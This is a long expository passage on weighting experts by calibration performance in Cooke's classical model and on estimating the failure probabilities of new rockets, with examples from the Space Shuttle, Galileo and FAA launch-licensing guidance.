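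Ten questions are a common choice, though Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that they reveal only gross differences between experts. Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because that would require 5% of the true values, or half a question, to fall in each outer range. The best possible counts are 1, 4, 4, 1, which score 0.83. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare an expert who has this top score with a hypothetical second expert who gives the same ranges but whose medians are exactly right on four questions. The second expert scores only 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between scores that are well above 0.05.

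### The information score

A well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be of much use. Colson and Cooke compare two experts' 90% ranges for the share of a population exposed to a hazard, one from 0.03 to 0.90 and the other from 0.05 to 0.10. If both experts are well calibrated, the narrower range is much more helpful.

To measure narrowness, the analyst first sets a background range for each question. This is the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, extended by 10% at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. A flat distribution over this range represents knowing nothing more than the range itself. The analyst then builds the expert's own distribution by spreading 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the probability evenly within the four intervals. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the background range that the intervals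 cover, the information score for the question is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the calibration questions. On a range of 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1, while 30, 50 and 70 score about 0.55, so doubling the width roughly halves the score. Width isn't everything, though. Hanea and Nane note that percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.1, because they pack 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

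Relative information has no units, which makes it easier to average over different questions than a standard deviation, which would change if the analyst switched from meters to kilometers. It also changes slowly. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Calibration therefore dominates the product of the two scores, and an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

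The background range depends on every expert's answers, so one extreme answer can stretch it and make the other experts look more informative. When answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, as they may for small failure rates, Hanea and Nane recommend a background distribution that is flat on a logarithmic scale.

### From scores to a pooled distribution

Writing Inf for the average information score and α for the cutoff, an expert's weight before rescaling is

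w = C × Inf if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The pooled distribution for a question is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where w₁, w₂, … are the experts' rescaled weights and f₁, f₂, … are their distributions. Practitioners call it the "decision maker", although it is only a calculated distribution.

Analysts usually try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff in turn. They score each resulting pooled distribution on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and information. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Analysts can also fix the cutoff at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it low enough to include everyone. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe, the calibration scores of nine experts ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and two experts received all the weight.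 Experts with zero weight still help to set the background ranges, and the analyst still reports their reasoning.

For example, engineers planning a plant with pumps of an untested design might want to know what percentage will need replacing within five years. Expert A's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5%, 15% and 25%, and Expert B's are 40%, 50% and 60%. On 20 calibration questions, the true answers fell into the four ranges set by these percentiles 2, 8, 8 and 2 times for A and 3, 7, 7 and 3 times for B, which gives calibration scores of 0.62 and 0.10. B gave narrower ranges on those questions and has an average information score of 1.5, against 1.0 for A. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.62 for A and about 0.16 for B, which rescale to weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

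| Percentage of pumps replaced | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Expert B | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Pooled, equal weights | 6 | 35 | 59 |
| Pooled, performance weights | 5 | 18 | 58 |

Performance weights lower the median from 35 to 18. They hardly change the 95th percentile, because B still has a fifth of the weight and thinks a figure of around 50 is likely. With a cutoff above 0.10, B would be excluded and only A's answer would remain.

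Nobody has run one of these pumps for five years. The calibration questions provide evidence about the experts instead, and the median moves only because A has been more reliable on other questions. According to Hanea and Nane, one of the method's main assumptions is that performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the questions of interest. If A and B misunderstand the new design in the same way, no choice of weights will correct the error.

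The assumption that experts who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on the unknowns is more plausible for some unknowns than others. Colson and Cooke's ideal case is the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle and for which related measurements exist in other organisms. They consider the method unsuitable where no relevant expertise or measurements exist, such as for the behavior of a god. Researchers dispute how much performance weights improve on equal weights in practice.

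### Averaging percentiles gives a different answer

Averaging the experts' percentiles would be simpler, but it would hide how much they disagree. With equal weights, A's and B's percentiles average 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. This 90% range is only 20 points wide, no wider than either expert's own. It implies a 90% chance that the true figure is between 22.5 and 42.5, whereas A thinks the chance is 12% and B thinks it is 13%.

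Averaging the distributions gives a 90% range of 6 to 59, with one peak around A's estimate and another around B's. Some statisticians prefer to average percentiles because they think averaged distributions are often too wide. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) reports that averaged percentiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

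### Why honest answers should pay

Experts who know an analyst will score them might distort their answers to gain influence. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if experts maximize their expected score only by stating what they believe.

Many natural rules fail this test. For example, suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and their score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. Saying 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, but saying 100% gives 0.70, so the forecaster has an incentive to exaggerate. The quadratic rule removes this incentive by setting the score to twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. Under this rule, saying 70% still gives an average of 0.58, but saying 100% gives only 0.40.

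In the classical model, experts can raise their information scores by narrowing their ranges, but this hurts their calibration scores more as the number of questions grows. An expert who gives 80% ranges but labels them as 90% ranges should expect shares of about 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For those shares, I(s, p) stays at 0.044 however many questions there are, but the formula multiplies it by 2*N*, so the calibration score falls from 0.83 with ten questions to 0.62 with twenty and 0.03 with a hundred. With enough questions it falls below any cutoff, and the expert's weight becomes zero however high the information score is. An honest expert's score does not tend to shrink this way. Cooke uses this to prove that the combined score, with its cutoff, is strictly proper in the long run.

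Real studies ask far too few questions to approximate the long run. With ten questions, the best shares anyone can achieve are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so a short test can barely detect this much exaggeration. The proof also concerns only probabilities averaged over all the questions, so an expert determined to cheat could aim for counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 by making some medians absurdly high and others absurdly low. An analyst who read the answers would probably notice.

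Cooke considered the more direct approach of searching for the weights that give the pooled distribution the best score. On real data, these weights generally didn't reflect how well individual experts had done. He rejected the approach because an expert's influence shouldn't look haphazard and because experts could try to game the method.

### Choosing the calibration questions

Scoring experts this way depends on finding good questions. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the classical model to trace foodborne disease, describes the ideal question as one whose answer nobody knows when the experts respond but which becomes known afterwards. The Great Lakes study came close to this ideal. Its 13 calibration questions were about figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the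 number of days people spent sport fishing in 2006. The questions of interest were about the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes.

Hanea and Nane rank calibration questions by subject and timing. Predictions about the same subject as the questions of interest are best. Predictions about a neighboring subject, or questions about past events in the same subject, are reasonable. Questions about past events in a neighboring subject are a last resort. In one of their examples, the question of interest was how a parasite affects an oyster species it had only recently infected. No data existed for that pair, so the calibration questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and another parasite in the same oyster species.

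Questions about the past are easier to find, and *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used questions about past price changes to weight experts' forecasts of future changes. But experts must not be able to look up the answers, so Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present when experts answer remotely. The questions should also require experts to weigh several uncertainties at once, as the questions of interest do, rather than just remember facts. The original advice was to use eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a typical one-day workshop.

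General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, would be much easier to write, but experts do no better on them than other people. According to Colson and Cooke, an expert's score on them also does not predict performance in the expert's own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution had significantly better calibration and information scores than their students on technical questions.

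Good questions can still be too similar. The chi-square formula assumes that they are independent. But if ten of them concern food prices in the same year and a war pushes up every price, the true values will all land high in the experts' ranges. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering questions with a shared cause. About 5% should have scored below 0.05, but in the worst case, with 100 questions, 68% did, because those questions carried only as much information as 13 independent ones.

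Cooke sees independence as something the decision maker wants from an expert. Experts who would widen their later ranges after seeing their early misses have admitted that the early ranges were too narrow. But Calleo shows that even an ideal forecaster's errors can be correlated when the questions share a cause the forecaster could not have foreseen.

A simple correction is to replace *N* in the formula with the effective number of independent questions. If 20 questions count as only ten independent ones, the score of the expert with shares of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% rises from 0.006 back up to 0.10, which clears a 0.05 cutoff. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions counted as only 11 to 13. The correction is uncertain because a single set of answers cannot fully distinguish a biased expert from one caught out by a surprise that affected several questions.

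### When the unknown is a single yes-or-no event

Many steps in a scenario tree are events that either happen or don't. For these, an expert gives one probability instead of three percentiles, so scoring can't rely on counting how many true answers fall in each of four intervals. Pooling is easier because the pooled probability is just the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. But scoring is harder, since an expert who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens may have been wrong or just unlucky.

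The analyst therefore has to group events to which the expert gave similar probabilities and compare the stated probability with the share that happened. The same formula applies, with two outcomes instead of four and one degree of freedom instead of three. If an expert gives 20 events a 10% chance each and four happen, twice as many as expected, the calibration score is 0.18, so the excess could easily be bad luck. If 20 out of 100 such events happen, the score is 0.003. An expert who uses ten different probabilities needs enough events in all ten groups. The analyst replaces the information score with entropy, which is highest for a probability of 50% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%.

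The quadratic rule can score events one at a time and encourages honesty, but Cooke argues that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. If an expert gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses, heads and tails earn the same score on every toss. The expert's total is the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, even though 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the expert's probabilities.

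Analysts can sometimes turn an event into a quantity by asking how often it would happen in 1,000 trials, but small counts cause problems. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert whose median estimate is that one of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower whole number available for the 5th percentile is zero. Because the model treats the scale as continuous, this would imply a 5% chance of zero or fewer diseased reefs, and so some chance of a negative number. A one-off event has no set of trials to ask about.

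The analyst also can't safely use weights from percentile questions for other kinds of questions. Hanea and Nane want calibration questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other, which a scenario tree also requires. They add that the yes-or-no version of the classical model has had few applications, and that Excalibur, the method's standard software, doesn't include it.

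Testing an expert's calibration takes the most questions when the events are rare. If an expert gives each of 20 events a 1% chance and is right, there is an 82% chance that none happens. If the true chance is 2%, there is still a 67% chance that none happens, so the result hardly helps distinguish the two cases. Even if exactly 2% of the events happened, it would take about 490 such questions for the expert's calibration score to fall to 0.05.

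## Whether weighting experts by performance improves the estimate

Weighting experts unequally is worthwhile only if experts differ in skill and those who do well on calibration questions also do well on other questions. Researchers can test both because practitioners of the classical model have kept their experts' answers. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 early panels, and anyone with the data can recalculate the results of those panels, or later ones, with different weights.

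### How much experts differ

Most experts do badly on calibration questions. In 33 studies that clients commissioned between 2006 and March 2015, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. If all 320 had been well calibrated, only about 16 should have fallen below 0.05. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies scored below 0.05. By June 2022, Cooke had counted 58 studies with 615 experts and 693 calibration questions.

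*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's calibration score on a panel was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 26 of the 33 panels, the best expert scored above 0.05, so most panels had at least one person whose ranges were believable.

Reputation doesn't seem to identify the experts who perform best. In a few studies where experts rated each other, those with higher ratings tended to score worse. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them worked about as well as weighting them equally. The data on both points are thin, but they are no reason to replace calibration questions with peer ratings or citation counts.

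Some of the gap must be luck. Bolger and Rowe had argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because reliable and valid measures of expertise are so hard to find, and they continued the dispute in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015). A reliable measure would rank the experts similarly on new questions, and a valid one would measure the skill needed to answer the questions of interest.

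A ten-question test is not very reliable at telling well-calibrated experts from overconfident ones. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a perfectly calibrated expert and a badly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert got the higher calibration score in 24% of tests with five questions and in 14% of tests with ten. Weights in real studies can also be unstable. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with eight experts and 23 questions, one expert had a weight of 0.77, but dropping a single question could raise it to 1 or lower it to 0.41. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 expert forecasts and found that differences between the questions were the main source of variation.

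Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. For each calibration question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its members, so each "scrambled" expert had a mix of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If experts differ only by luck, a real panel should look like a typical scrambled one. But if one expert is good and the rest are poor, scrambling gives nearly everyone mostly poor answers, and high scores become rare.

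In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. By a rough calculation, the differences between experts might be pure noise in about a fifth of the panels. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others over a set of questions, but it doesn't show that ten questions are enough to identify the best expert on a particular panel.

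### Testing the weights on questions left out

The easiest way to compare the two pooled distributions is to score them on the calibration questions themselves. Performance weights got a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. In the one exception, the procedure gave all the weight to an expert whose calibration score was only 0.03, compared with 0.37 for equal weights.

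Such a result proves little because the weights are tested on the same questions used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. The ideal test would compare the estimates with the true values of the quantities of interest, but these rarely become known in time. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and scoring the result on the others.

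Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur about 21% of the time, so Clemen found no real evidence of an advantage. He compared equal weights to an index fund, which expert stock pickers never seem able to beat.

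In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but thought the design was unfair. Removing a question shifts weight from the experts who answered it well to those who answered it badly, and the pooled distribution is then used to predict that answer. Cooke later illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled probability of heads is 0.5.

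If the analyst now removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the remaining tosses, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the pooled probability of heads rises to 0.68. The removed tail therefore gets a probability of only 0.32. By symmetry, each head also gets 0.32 when it is the toss removed. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecasts give the actual outcomes only about 1% of the probability that equal weights give them, or (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, although the two methods would have made identical forecasts for ten new tosses.

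The bias is real, but its size in actual studies is unclear. In the interview with Nane and Hanea, Cooke estimates it very roughly as the difference between Clemen's success rate and the 84% in his own later work. Those figures come from different sets of studies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of removing one question at a time.

In 2008 Cooke instead split the questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Thirteen studies had enough questions, which gave 26 runs, and performance weights won 20. The probability of 20 or more wins by chance is about 0.005, not the 0.0012 he reported, which is the probability of 21 or more. This calculation also treats the runs as independent, although the two runs from each study share the same experts. Performance weights won both runs in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one of the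 two runs in each of the other two.

One of the split results came from ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical center. Equal weights had the higher combined score in the first run (0.18 against 0.16), and performance weights had the higher score in the second (0.07 against 0.05). In both runs, the performance-weighted distribution was narrower but less well calibrated. This is only one panel, but its results don't suggest that performance weighting works especially well in space engineering.

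Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every possible split of the calibration questions between setting the weights and testing them. A study with ten questions has 1,022 such splits, and one with 17 has 131,070. Many are poor tests, since one or two questions are hardly enough to distinguish good experts from bad ones. Colson and Cooke used a corrected version of Eggstaff's software but preferred to set the weights on 80% of the questions, because the weights then resemble those the study would use. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for the weights and keep two for the test.

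| How the weights were tested | Cases | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| On the same questions (Colson and Cooke) | 33 studies | 32 |
| On the same questions (Cooke, 2022) | 58 studies | 53 |
| One question left out at a time (Clemen) | 14 studies | 9 |
| Half left out (Cooke, 2008) | 26 runs | 20 |
| Every possible split (Eggstaff and colleagues) | 62 studies | 45 |
| 20% left out (Colson and Cooke) | 33 studies | 26 |
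| 20% left out (Cooke and colleagues) | 49 studies | 42 |

The rows overlap (the 33 studies are among the 49, for example), so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence. The choice of 80% also helps performance weights somewhat. When Colson and Cooke averaged over splits of all sizes, the wins fell from 26 to 23. Even so, if the two methods were equally good, 42 wins in 49 studies would happen only about once in five million times, and no plausible objection to the splits would overturn a result that strong.

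### What the advantage consists of

A win over equal weights doesn't show how much performance weights improve the estimate. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights had a combined score about 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights. When they held back 20% of the questions for testing, the ratio fell to about 1.4. They call the loss of calibration on new questions the "out-of-sample penalty".

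With the 49 studies, the ratio on new questions was about 1.6. The average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. Both scores are acceptable, but almost any reasonable forecast can get an acceptable score when the test has only two or three questions. Performance weights did better overall because their distributions were narrower. In Colson and Cooke's data, their information score was about twice that of equal weights, which is roughly equivalent to a 90% range half as wide.

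Whether this is an improvement depends on what the estimate is for. An engineer choosing between two designs may accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for a range half as wide. Someone who must plan for the worst plausible outcome may prefer the wider range, because a mistake at the upper end does much more harm than some vagueness in the middle. Colson and Cooke themselves suggest that an analyst might use equal weights in a study where performance weights fail on the questions left out.

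Performance weighting yields a smaller gain for a single best guess. Cooke and colleagues compared 570 predictions with the true values. The plain average of the experts' medians typically had an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted median and 1.46 times that of the median from an equal-weighted distribution. Equal weights therefore had an error only about 13% larger than performance weights. Most of the improvement over the plain average came from pooling the experts' whole distributions.

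In a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study, for example, analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

Performance weighting helps most when a panel has an outstanding member. In the 49 studies, its combined score on new questions was about 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and about 1.2 times otherwise. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions made less difference. If every expert is poorly calibrated, there is no good one to weight more heavily. In one study of five Spanish experts, performance weights raised the pooled calibration score from about 0.00001 to 0.00004,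 which counts as a win for performance weighting even though both scores are very low.

These comparisons mostly use the classical model's own definition of a good forecast, and other definitions can rank experts differently. In an example from Cooke, two forecasters each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten values from 5% to 95% on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the days given 5%, 15 of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The quadratic rule gives the second forecaster the higher score, 0.835 against 0.665, because it also rewards telling wet days from dry ones.

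Cooke considers this a fault in the rule because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but that forecaster would still be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 expert estimates and found that the measures behave differently. An analyst therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before calling one expert better than another.

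### The ice-sheet panels

Ice sheets are a hard case for expert judgment because people need estimates of their contribution to future sea level long before anyone can observe it. In 2012, a panel of ten experts answered 11 calibration questions, on which performance weights had a combined score of 0.64 and equal weights had 0.25. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation, this was one of the seven studies in which equal weights did better on the questions left out.

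A larger panel in 2018, for a study that Bamber and colleagues published in 2019, had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Agreeing on the best set of questions took longer than thinking them up. The choice of weights then made a large difference to the scores:

| 2018 ice-sheet panel | Calibration | Information | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Performance weights | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

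These figures favor performance weighting, which gave a narrower and much better calibrated distribution, but the weights were fragile. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one version. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

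Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation supports the general method but not any specific set of weights. This matters for the sea-level estimates, which depend on one specific set. Analysts can report how those estimates change when a question or an expert is removed, but they can't yet compare the estimates with the eventual rise in sea level.

Faster feedback is possible in some fields. The classical model was a key part of decision-making during a volcanic eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995, and the observatory's repeated elicitations have produced a lot of data on expert performance. Colson and Cooke left those panels out of their comparison because many of the same experts took part repeatedly, while the statistical test treats panels as independent. In a few other studies the quantities of interest later became known, but the case for performance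 weights rests mainly on cross-validation.

### From calibration questions to the question of interest

Cross-validation tests whether experts' skill carries over from one calibration question to another on the same panel. Bolger and Rowe doubt whether skill on questions with known answers carries over to questions that need expert judgment because nobody knows the answer. In his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objected that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. They answered that only experimental evidence would settle whether unequal weights are useful.

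In the interview with Nane and Hanea, Cooke calls it "just a bald assumption" that calibration questions can't represent the questions of interest. He asks critics whether, on the questions of interest, they would give the same weight to an expert who was accurate and informative on the calibration questions as to one who was massively overconfident. If they would, he says, the calibration questions have failed in their purpose.

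This is persuasive only when the two sets of questions call for similar knowledge. Cooke is right that a critic should look at the data, but the data come only from questions with known answers. The shuffling test also uses only such questions, so it can't show whether skill carries over to a different kind of question.

The record also consists almost entirely of quantities that can take many values, in sciences where experts learn from measurements. Those experts had seen many similar quantities before the analyst asked about a new one. A catastrophe that has never happened is a single yes-or-no event, and experts have no earlier examples to learn from.

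As with other rare events, waiting for the outcome would probably do little to show which experts are better forecasters. If one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen, the evidence favors the first expert by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1.

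## Estimating the failure rate of spacecraft before they fly

Space engineers also have to estimate the probability of rare failures before a rocket's first launch, but they can usually learn from older machines. The first few launches add little information. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) point out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that a single success proves only that the rocket's reliability isn't zero. Showing with 95% confidence that a rocket fails less than once in 1,000 launches would take about 3,000 consecutive successful launches. Engineers have therefore turned to the records of other rockets, tests of individual parts and their own judgment, but these sources can give very different estimates for the same rocket.

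### The Space Shuttle and Galileo's plutonium

After a bleak estimate for Apollo, NASA largely stopped estimating failure rates because its administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm". *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) explains that NASA had to start again because of Galileo, a probe bound for Jupiter. NASA planned to launch Galileo on the Space Shuttle, and an accident during launch could scatter the plutonium it carried.

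To estimate the probability of a plutonium release, analysts multiply the probability of a launch accident by the probability that the accident breaks open the plutonium's containers. Suppose, for illustration, that one accident in 200 would do so. If one launch in 35 ends in an accident, the chance of a release is 1 in 7,000. If one launch in 100,000 does, the chance is 1 in 20 million. People seriously proposed both of these launch accident rates for the Shuttle.

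The figure of 1 in 35 came from R. K. Weatherwax of SERA Inc. in 1983. A year earlier, another firm, J. H. Wiggins Co., had put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) reports that Wiggins relied on engineering judgment, while Weatherwax took a similar approach but made more use of failure records.

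NASA knew about those records when it made the lower estimate. Jones writes that the first study identified the solid-fuel boosters as the greatest risk and found that such boosters had failed in about 1 in 40 launches. NASA set that record aside and, as an "engineering judgment", used figures of 1 in 1,000 and sometimes as low as 1 in 10,000. The Air Force criticized this "arbitrary assignment of risk levels" and thought the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's figures made the Shuttle's boosters 25 to 250 times safer than the record. An engineer could reasonably have expected some improvement, since these boosters had to carry people, but the Air Force found "no quantitative justification at all" for the figures NASA used.

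NASA's management put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle on any given flight at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose one. The agency's Johnson Space Center gave the same probability for a booster failure in an internal safety analysis. Managers trusted careful design and quality control to keep the Shuttle safe, but they did not check this confidence against how often rockets fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

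The Shuttle's first 24 flights did little to settle the argument. The chance of 24 successes in a row was about 50% if Weatherwax was right and almost 100% if management was right, so the successes favored management by only 2 to 1. Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, and the evidence from all 25 flights favored Weatherwax by about 1,400 to 1. NASA later reconstructed the risk of the first flight as about 1 in 12, which was higher than Weatherwax's estimate.

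Galileo finally flew in October 1989. In 1992 statisticians published an estimate of the risk its boosters had posed, based on the failure records of five military solid-rocket programs and Shuttle flights from before and after Challenger. They put the probability of a catastrophic booster failure at 1 in 60, with a 90% interval from 1 in 578 to 1 in 21. Even the low end of that interval is more than 100 times the figure management had used.

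### Borrowing strength from other rockets

An analyst with records from five older booster programs can use a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the Shuttle's failure probability. The model gives each program its own failure probability and assumes that all of these probabilities come from a common distribution, such as Beta(*a*, *b*). This is a compromise between pooling all the launches as if every program had the same failure probability, which ignores real differences between the boosters, and using only the Shuttle's own flights, which leaves very little data.

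The older programs determine how wide the common distribution is. If their failure rates differ no more than luck would explain, the distribution is narrow, and the old records reveal a lot about a new booster. If some programs failed constantly and others hardly ever, the distribution is wide and the old records are less informative. Updating this prior in the usual way gives a program with *x* failures in *n* launches an estimated failure probability of

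(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The evidence from the older programs therefore carries the same weight as *a* + *b* launches. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength" because the estimate for a program with few launches relies on data from the others.

In the empirical Bayes version, the analyst finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the older programs and then treats them as known. A fully hierarchical model also includes uncertainty about *a* and *b*, which usually makes the final interval wider. With only five older programs, that uncertainty is large. This is probably why several of these methods gave similar best estimates but substantially different intervals in the 1992 analysis.

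All the versions assume that, before any launches, an analyst would have no reason to expect the new booster to do better or worse than the old ones did. Data from military boosters can show how much those boosters differ from one another, but not whether a booster for a crewed spacecraft is of the same kind. Engineers have to judge that from its design and from how its makers work.

### A worked example from early launches

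Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had flown at least five times by the end of 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches in their first five flights (28%) failed. The failure rate over all launches of the 19 systems was 6.8%. An analyst who used that long-run rate for a new rocket would make it look about four times safer than new rockets have usually been.

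Suppose that a new rocket is about to fly and the analyst takes the 75 early launches as its analog. At full weight, the prior is Beta(21, 54). If the analyst thinks the old rockets are only loosely similar, the same average can count as just five launches, which gives Beta(1.4, 3.6). Both priors start at 28%, but they respond very differently to new launches:

| What the 75 old launches count as | Before launch | After 5 successes | After 20 successes | After 4 successes and 1 failure |
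|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 launches | 28% | 26% | 22% | 28% |
| 15 launches | 28% | 21% | 12% | 26% |
| 5 launches | 28% | 14% | 6% | 24% |

After five successes, the estimated failure rate is 21/80, or about 26%, if the prior has full weight, and 1.4/10, or 14%, if it has the weight of five launches. After 20 successes, the first estimate is four times the second. If the rocket instead fails once in its first five launches, the two estimates nearly agree, because that failure rate is close to the mean of both priors.

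The old launches give some guidance on the weight. If all 15 systems had the same 28% failure probability, chance alone would give their failure counts a variance of about 1.0. The actual variance is 0.97, with counts ranging from none in five for the Shuttle and Ukraine's Zenit to three in five for Soyuz, Atlas and India's PSLV and GSLV. An empirical Bayes calculation would show no sign that the systems differed, which supports something close to full weight. But 15 systems are too few to be sure, because counts this similar would still turn up about one time in ten if the failure probabilities varied as much as the five-launch prior implies.

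The choice of old rockets matters at least as much as the weight given to their record. Another database covers the first two flights of rockets launched since 1980 and leaves out new developers. It has 15 failures in 151 launches, or about 10%. An analyst who gave this record full weight would start at 10% and hardly move after five successes. After watching the same five launches, analysts could therefore defend either 10% or 26%, depending on whether they think the new rocket's makers are experienced or beginners. People modeling AI catastrophes have no comparable record to draw on.

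### Licensing new rockets

American regulators have to turn this argument into a rule, because a failed launch can drop debris on people. In 2000 the FAA proposed a fixed failure probability of 0.31 for any rocket's first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. A later FAA guide describes that method as rigid. A rocket with 14 straight successes would have had the same official failure probability as one with 14 straight failures.

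Under the current rules, the estimate for a vehicle with fewer than two flights must account for earlier flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance that the agency opened for comment in August 2025, describes how an operator can judge similarity. The operator compares the vehicles, the rigor of their safety work and the experience of the organizations that built them. Companies that prefer to "fail fast" and fix problems afterwards, for example, tend to have more failures in early flights than traditional government programs. The operator can then weight each past flight from 0, for no similarity, to 1, for a flight as relevant as one of the vehicle's own.

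An example in the draft shows how much the grouping can matter. New vehicles from new operators failed in 19 of their first 67 flights, which is again 28%. The FAA then divided them by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new:

| Group | Failures | Flights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Medium | 4 | 27 | 15% |
| Low | 5 | 26 | 19% |

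The "medium" group did slightly better than the "low" group, and the FAA concludes that the two are too alike to separate. The "high" group is clearly different, though it has only 14 flights. Placing a new rocket in the wrong group could change its estimated failure probability by a factor of four or five. An analyst who tries enough ways of dividing the flights will also find a group whose record is terrible by chance. The FAA therefore wants a logical reason for each division. Its example of a division without one is separating every fourth flight from the rest.

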